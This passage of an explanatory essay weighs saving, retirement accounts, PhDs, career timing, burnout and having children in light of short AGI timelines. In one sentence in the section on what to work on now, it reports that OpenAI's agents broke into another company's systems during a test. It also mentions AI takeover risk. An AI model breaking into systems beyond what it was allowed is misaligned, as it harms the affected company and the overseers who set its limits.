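Maresca admits that the saving figures are extreme, and some of his assumptions are very strong. He assumes that all households have the same wealth and beliefs, and that the total amount of AI labor is fixed. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that, in reality, savings would pay for data centers and bring the benefits of AI sooner, so high saving would not be self-defeating. Maresca accepted that his model leaves this out, and thought both effects were probably at work.

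The model is a poor forecast of current interest rates, which are far below 10%, but it may still be useful to an individual saver. Most people aren't competing for capital yet, so someone who starts early could increase his share. His gain depends on λ and on his wealth. At a λ of 4, a household with half the average capital gets only a sixteenth as much AI labor as an average one. Doubling a small amount of savings would then achieve little, and poorer households would depend mainly on governments to redistribute the gains.

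### Which account to use

In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Kaufman addressed people who save but avoid US retirement accounts so they can withdraw their money at any time. He thought this was often a mistake, because the chance of needing the money in old age was large enough to plan for and the accounts were less restrictive than they looked.

Workers contribute to a traditional 401(k) before tax and pay income tax on withdrawals. With a Roth account, they pay the tax first and withdraw tax-free in retirement (Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, *Roth IRA and Roth 401(k)*). The IRS, the US tax agency, usually charges an extra 10% on taxable withdrawals made before age 59½. Savers can also use an IRA, an individual account that does not depend on an employer.

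Kaufman noted that a saver can move a Roth 401(k) into a Roth IRA and withdraw the original contributions without tax or penalty. He said that bankruptcy law protects roughly the first $1.5 million in retirement savings, that people who win lawsuits against the saver cannot seize a 401(k), and that means tests for public benefits generally ignore these accounts. These protections could help someone who loses their job.

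He also wrote that five years after opening a Roth account, a saver can take out the gains tax-free before age 59½, for example through "substantially equal periodic payments". Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the effects of advanced AI, called this a catastrophic error. Under the official rules, equal payments avoid the extra 10% tax but not the income tax on the gains. Roth earnings are tax-free only if the account is at least five years old and the owner is at least 59½, disabled or dead, according to the Tax Policy Center.

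Equal payments also release money slowly. The IRS's *Substantially equal periodic payments* gives the example of a 50-year-old with $400,000 in an IRA, who can take out between about $11,000 and $22,000 in the first year. At the higher rate, he would withdraw $110,000 over five years, and about $390,000 would remain if his investments earned 5% a year. He has to keep to the schedule until he is 59½. If he takes out more, he also owes the 10% early-withdrawal tax on all his earlier payments, with interest.

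Kaufman answered Shulman with an example. A saver who pays 24% tax on income and 15% on capital gains puts $100,000 of salary into each type of account, and the investments double and then grow by another 30%. Kaufman concluded that for early withdrawals, a Roth account was only slightly worse than an ordinary investment account, but he had taxed the whole sale from the ordinary account instead of only the gain. With that corrected, the saver would have about $30,000 left in the ordinary account after withdrawing $152,000, not the $19,000 Kaufman calculated, compared with $7,000 in the Roth account.

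Shulman thought the example was too mild. People with short timelines often own AI shares that have risen many times over, and some pay the top federal rates. Those who do would pay 47% on Roth gains withdrawn early (37% income tax plus the extra 10%), compared with 23.8% on gains in an ordinary account. The table compares Kaufman's saver with a top-rate saver whose investments rise tenfold. Both cash out completely, without planning ahead, and their tax rates never change.

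| Account | Kaufman's saver, early | Kaufman's saver, after 59½ | Top-rate saver, early | Top-rate saver, after 59½ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional 401(k) | $172,000 | $198,000 | $530,000 | $630,000 |
| Roth 401(k) | $156,000 | $198,000 | $364,000 | $630,000 |
| Ordinary account | $179,000 | $179,000 | $495,000 | $495,000 |

For Kaufman's saver, a Roth account beats an ordinary account if he has at least about a 56% chance of leaving the money until age 59½, counting only futures in which he uses it. For the top-rate saver, the threshold is about 49%. A traditional account beats an ordinary one for Kaufman's saver if that chance is at least 30%, and for the top-rate saver even if he withdraws early. So Shulman's objection is a good reason for people with short timelines to avoid Roth accounts, but not retirement accounts in general. Shulman preferred traditional contributions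 and kept his Roth money as insurance in case AI progress collapsed.

A traditional account also suits someone who loses his job, because he can withdraw money in a year when he has little other income and pays a lower tax rate. Some employers allow withdrawals only after a worker leaves, so losing his job would give him access. Unemployment alone does not exempt him from the extra 10% tax on early withdrawals, so he would still want some cash outside the account. The IRS makes exceptions for people who leave an employer at 55 or later, for some health insurance premiums paid from an IRA while unemployed, and for emergency withdrawals of up to $1,000 a year.

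Employer matching can matter more than any of these differences. If an employer adds 50 cents to every dollar, Kaufman's saver could empty his traditional account early, pay the extra tax and keep about $257,000, compared with $179,000 from an ordinary account. He has to stay in the job long enough to keep the match.

### What people do

Kaufman has since changed his own plans. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, 2026), he reports that he and his wife gave away 81% of their income in 2025, partly by drawing on savings. He expects savings to improve their lives only if the world stays fairly normal, which he considers increasingly unlikely. He now thinks they should stop contributing to retirement accounts to donate more. His 2025 contributions were all pre-tax. If he is wrong, they would still have about $1 million after paying off their house, and he estimates an income of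 around $100,000 a year, including rent from tenants.

Others have kept saving. In early 2024, after seeing Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's video model Sora, one reader of the Effective Altruism Forum regretted every dollar he had put into his pension, but at least two others in the same discussion were still contributing to theirs. When Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on 18 November 2026, the first two replies both favored saving. One argued that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%. These anecdotes come from people who chose to discuss their finances, so we can't tell from them how common either choice is.

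Economists found more systematic evidence during the Cold War. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod analyzed telephone surveys from April and October 1990 and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. The fear was common enough to affect the whole economy. In a Gallup poll at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans thought a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not, and by 1989 this had fallen to 29%.

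*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared 19 wealthy countries between 1981 and 1984. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. This looks too large to be the direct effect of fear. If a tenth of the people in a country that saved 15% of its income stopped saving, the rate would fall by only about 1.5 points, assuming they had saved as much as everyone else. Fearful countries probably differed in other ways too. Slemrod had also found a large effect in US saving over time in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), but he did not consider it conclusive.

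The surveys of individuals are the best evidence that people who expect catastrophe save less. They are weaker evidence about AI, because people may also expect AI to make everyone rich or to shift income from workers to shareholders, which nobody expected of nuclear war. Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell after AI releases, which could mean that some investors respond to AI by saving more.

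## Career timing and other long-term choices

People can adjust their savings rate every month, but a career is harder to redirect. A PhD can take five or six years, and someone who expects AGI soon may doubt that he will have time to use it. He also has to decide how much to plan for an ordinary life.

### Extra weight on short timelines

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that people should act as if short timelines were more likely than they are, because they have more influence if AGI comes soon. Suppose someone gives short timelines a 20% probability and thinks his work would do five times as much good if they are right. Short timelines then get a weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and longer ones get 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Short timelines make up 1 / 1.8, or about 56%, of the total weight, so he should plan mainly for them even though he considers them unlikely.

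A person may have more influence if AGI comes soon, mainly because few people work on AI safety now and many more will join if AGI takes longer. It is also easier to tell which companies, techniques and politicians will matter if AGI is near. But they would also have less time to learn, recruit or build anything. A student who can't do much for three years might have only half as much influence if AGI comes soon as if it comes later. If he gives short timelines a 20% probability, weighting by influence would reduce their share of his decision to 11%.

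Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought estimates that, if AI does not seize control, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, mainly because a few people are less likely to end up with most of the power. Someone who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could cut it by more than that. Donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well so quickly. For work on other problems, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, Forethought favors planning for timelines of more than ten years.

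Returns also diminish as more people act on Kokotajlo's argument. If each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, a field that gives short timelines 56% of the weight should give them 56% of its effort. Above that share, the next person does more good by preparing for a later AGI. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that a field evenly split between short, medium and long timelines might allocate 70% of its people to short ones and 15% to each of the others. Under the same assumption, this implies that work does about 4.7 times as much good if AGI comes soon as it does if AGI comes later.

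The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that people in AI safety already put too much effort into short timelines. In *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026), he gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years. He thinks there is a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, about the time a new book takes to have an impact. A book would therefore keep 80% of its expected value, and he now thinks he was too quick to rule out writing another. One reader replied that most people should still focus on short timelines, partly because that work stays useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if it comes sooner.

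### When training pays

A toy model, which none of these writers uses, illustrates how timelines affect the choice between training and working now. Suppose that work does good only until AGI arrives, that the yearly chance of AGI is constant, and that M is the median number of years until it comes. The chance that AGI has not arrived after k years is then 2^(−k/M). Someone who trains for k years, and does nothing useful meanwhile, keeps only that fraction of his expected working time. Training pays only if it multiplies his later output by more than

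2^(k/M).

| Median time to AGI | Extra output needed after 1 year of training | After 2 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 41% | 100% | 466% |
| 5 years | 15% | 32% | 100% |
| 10 years | 7% | 15% | 41% |
| 20 years | 4% | 7% | 19% |

The model overstates what a student gives up when the training itself is useful or paid. If he does half as much good during training as he would in a job, five years of training at M = 5 need to raise his later output by only 50%. The required increase is also smaller if his work still matters after AGI. Retirement makes it larger, so for someone with 40 working years ahead, the 19% in the last row becomes 27%.

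Nobody knows M, either. Someone who gives equal odds to M = 5 and M = 20 needs about 29% more output to justify five years of training. This is close to the figure for M = 20 because most of his expected working years come from the case where AGI arrives late. If he also thinks a year's work does five times as much good when M is 5 as when M is 20, he needs 53% more output.

An essay by tlevin for Multiplier (2026) shows how easily such assumptions can reverse a decision. Its example is a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027 and makes someone 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, taking the degree and skipping it are equally good, since five years at 1.4 times the output equal seven ordinary years. If the calculation uses a range of arrival dates instead, taking the degree is slightly better.

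The essay then uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI. He estimates that 15% of the importance of these decisions falls before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and the rest later. The student gives up 15 points and gains 40% of 45, or 18, so the degree is still the better choice. But if work before 2029 counts three times as much, the student gives up 45 points for the same 18. The loss and gain would be equal at a multiplier of 1.2. The threefold figure comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin admits it may be totally wrong. tlevin is on leave from a master's program and will probably not go back.

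### Whether to start a PhD

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, argued that a student's suitability for a particular PhD matters more than timelines. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023), he used a Metaculus forecast with a median of July 2027, a 9% chance that AGI, as Metaculus defined it, had already arrived, and a 41% chance that it would come after January 2029. A six-year delay would leave a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so a PhD would need to slightly more than double the student's impact to be worth the delay. Lawsen thought even this overstated the loss, because PhD students do research and because work after AGI probably still has some value.

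One reader objected that Lawsen had treated every year before AGI as equally valuable. The AI safety field was probably growing by at least 40% a year, and might still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived, so one more person would make less difference later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year can't replace ten people working for ten years. The lower value of later work could matter more than the timelines themselves. If the same work loses 15% of its value with each year of delay, the threshold for five years of training more than doubles, to about 4.5 times the output at M = 5 and 2.7 times at M = 20.

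Lawsen replied that a PhD mostly replaces a person's least experienced years. He also thought researchers would know better what to work on shortly before AGI, and that people who can lead research may become more valuable as beginners join the field. Gleave makes a related case in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, where he argues that research leads are one of the main shortages in AI safety. He thinks independent research and engineering jobs are usually much worse than a PhD at training them.

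*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives students interested in AI safety the opposite advice. Its author quit a PhD in Germany and is less confident that the arguments apply elsewhere. One commenter on the post had regularly given up on experiments for lack of computing power. Lawsen had similarly noted that if AGI comes soon, it will probably develop from today's leading systems, which are harder to study at a university than in industry.

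Applying to PhD programs commits a student to very little. bilalchughtai (2024) recommends it in *You should consider applying to PhDs soon* for people who have finished a short AI safety program and have no immediate plans, because it takes fairly little effort and keeps the option open. Leaving a PhD is also easier than getting into one. But as Lawsen pointed out, a student who waits until AGI arrives to change his mind about the PhD will have waited too long.

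Another commenter thought a PhD could plausibly triple the quality of someone's research. In the toy model, that justifies five years of training if AGI's median date is more than about 3.2 years away. To be worthwhile, a PhD would need to raise output by only about a third with Ord's median of 2038, but more than twentyfold with a median at the end of 2027. Lawsen is right that suitability can outweigh a modest change in timelines, but it can't outweigh a difference this large.

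### What to work on now

In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024), Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, recommended skipping preparation wherever possible. For example, someone who planned to spend a year at an unimportant machine-learning company to qualify for a job at a company building AGI might consider applying for that job immediately. He thought people outside AI companies would have little influence, and that they should multiply the importance of their research by the chance that an AI company would use it.

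Jurkovic's advice is now much more urgent. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), he puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He argues that in many scenarios where companies do not solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or strict limits on the pace of development within 6–12 months. He therefore wants most nontechnical people in AI safety to lobby AI companies or California's government. He would have them lobby the federal government if there were an incident about ten times as serious as the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. A campaign like this gets results quickly if it works, but it is a poor choice for someone with no access to the people they need to persuade.

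80,000 Hours gives advice for a wider range of timelines. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), it said that most of the very best ways to have an impact now involve AGI, but that not everyone trying to do good should work on it. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd told Qureshi (2026) that plans should allow for AGI by 2029, a later arrival, and a decades-long plateau. He does not think everyone has to bet on the earliest date. A senior official may have the most influence immediately, while a new graduate may have more after a few years. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview, Todd suggested asking when your impact will peak instead of when AGI will arrive.

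Todd thinks many people can move into AI risk work within months. He recommends taking a short course, producing a piece of work to show employers, and asking organizations what would make you their best candidate in three months. These organizations often need managers, accountants and communicators as well as researchers. People who can't move yet can donate or prepare to switch later, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*.

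This suits people who already have useful skills better than the student who wrote *How do I plan my life*. The student was due to graduate in 2028, could not finish a PhD before 2031, and was considering dropping out. Leaving college early helps only if the student has something useful to do with the time. Todd was also skeptical of advising students who could do white-collar work to become plumbers, because white-collar pay is still so much higher that AI might take a long time to reverse the difference. He would look first for white-collar jobs that rely on management or social skills.

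### Sprint or marathon

Someone who expects only a few years of useful work may be tempted to work to exhaustion. Suppose he raises his output by 30% for two years, then burns out and does no work for a year. In the toy model, he roughly breaks even if M is two years, because AGI has a good chance of arriving before he burns out. If M is five years, he loses about 35% more output than he gains.

AGI forecasts can move in both directions. In December 2024, Jurkovic's median forecast for AGI was 2027. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029, because AI had affected the real world less than he expected. In November 2026 he moved it back to around the end of 2027. Someone who started a three-year sprint in December 2024 and followed his forecasts would have expected to have almost four years left in February 2026, and about one year left that November. Jurkovic advised against working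 many more hours, since people would need to be in good shape when AI progress was at its fastest. He thought the habits that suit a ten-year effort also suit a three-year one.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) worries about deadlines that always seem close. Valentine thinks people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 comes and the situation feels basically as it did in June 2025. The proposal resembles a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if its price falls to a set level. But Valentine could not say precisely what would count as "basically" the same, so anyone who wants to carry on can argue that things have changed.

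Evidence on how short timelines affect people's well-being is mostly anecdotal. One person on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose timelines had shortened by about 20 years within a few months, compared the change to a terminal diagnosis. They sought counseling, and antidepressants helped. They kept saving for retirement but spent more freely, gave more parties and moved into AI work. Such accounts show that short timelines can cause distress, but not how common burnout is in AI safety or how much of it comes from timelines.

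### Keeping an ordinary life

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks AGI would very likely wipe out everything of value if it came reasonably soon. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023), he still told readers that "Normal Life is Worth Living". He argued that a normal future might happen, and that people who are unprepared for it will feel the stress now. He added that people who have given up too much may find it harder to admit a mistake, and that living for the moment would feel empty within a year.

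Mowshowitz advised readers to stay flexible but not to abandon their jobs yet. He warned that people who go into AI to help usually end up making it more powerful, which is a serious objection to Jurkovic's advice to apply directly to AGI companies. He also opposed large debts other than a mortgage, because people who intend to repay a loan can't spend much more freely by taking one. Jurkovic advised against debt because it could jeopardize a security clearance.

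Mowshowitz's advice assumes that there is time for people to face the consequences of reckless choices. In 2023 he said this was true even on the most extreme timelines he had seen, which gave a high probability of doom within the decade. In November 2026, he reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a potential AI takeover within 6–12 months. Christiano was describing a possibility. Someone certain of a takeover that soon could spend everything and expect never to face the consequences, but a person who sees even a fair chance of survival may still have to live with them.

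Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, has described planning for different futures at work and at home. He thinks AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He takes this into account at work because AI could make it easier to create pathogens, and a detection system has to be ready in time. At home, he was saving for retirement, booking dance performances a year ahead and raising his children for a world like the recent past.

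Kaufman reasoned that if AI makes everyone rich or kills everyone, his personal choices will make little difference. They matter most in an ordinary future, where AI is only about as important as the internet. This is Kokotajlo's argument in reverse. If Kaufman gave the ordinary future a 20% chance, and his personal choices mattered five times as much in it as in the others, he should give it 56% of the weight when making them.

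That reasoning is weaker for futures between the extremes, such as one in which AI mainly enriches owners of capital. One commenter added that if AI makes it possible to live for a million years, whether someone does could depend on their health and money at the crucial moment. Kaufman does make some allowance for AI. He is wary of investments that lock up money and has wondered whether his solar panels were a mistake. He is also a little more willing to put up with his joint problems rather than accept short-term discomfort for a long-term improvement, because medicine may advance quickly.

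### Children

Mowshowitz advised people who are worried about AI to have children anyway. He thought children make their parents' lives and the world better even if the world then ends, and he would rather exist briefly than never exist. He also didn't think having children necessarily means doing much less useful work, because there is a limit to how much creative work anyone can do in a day. He could think of very few people for whom the answer was less clear, all of them working on the problem or uniquely placed to help. He would not hide the danger from his own children, but he saw no use in telling them that they might not grow up.

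Someone could accept that a short life is worth living and still object to creating a child who is likely to die young and afraid. Mowshowitz's preference for his own existence does not settle whether that objection is right, and it is little help in deciding when to have a child.

Kaufman suggested that short timelines might be a reason either to wait or to have children earlier than planned. He would ask how much of the wish for a child depends on distant things like seeing the child grow up or having grandchildren. Someone who mainly looks forward to raising a young child has more reason to start soon. Waiting might allow parents to use embryo selection or genome editing, and they would know more about how AI was turning out. But people who wait may never become parents, and they can't make up for lost time as easily as someone who has put off saving, especially if they are already in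 their late thirties.
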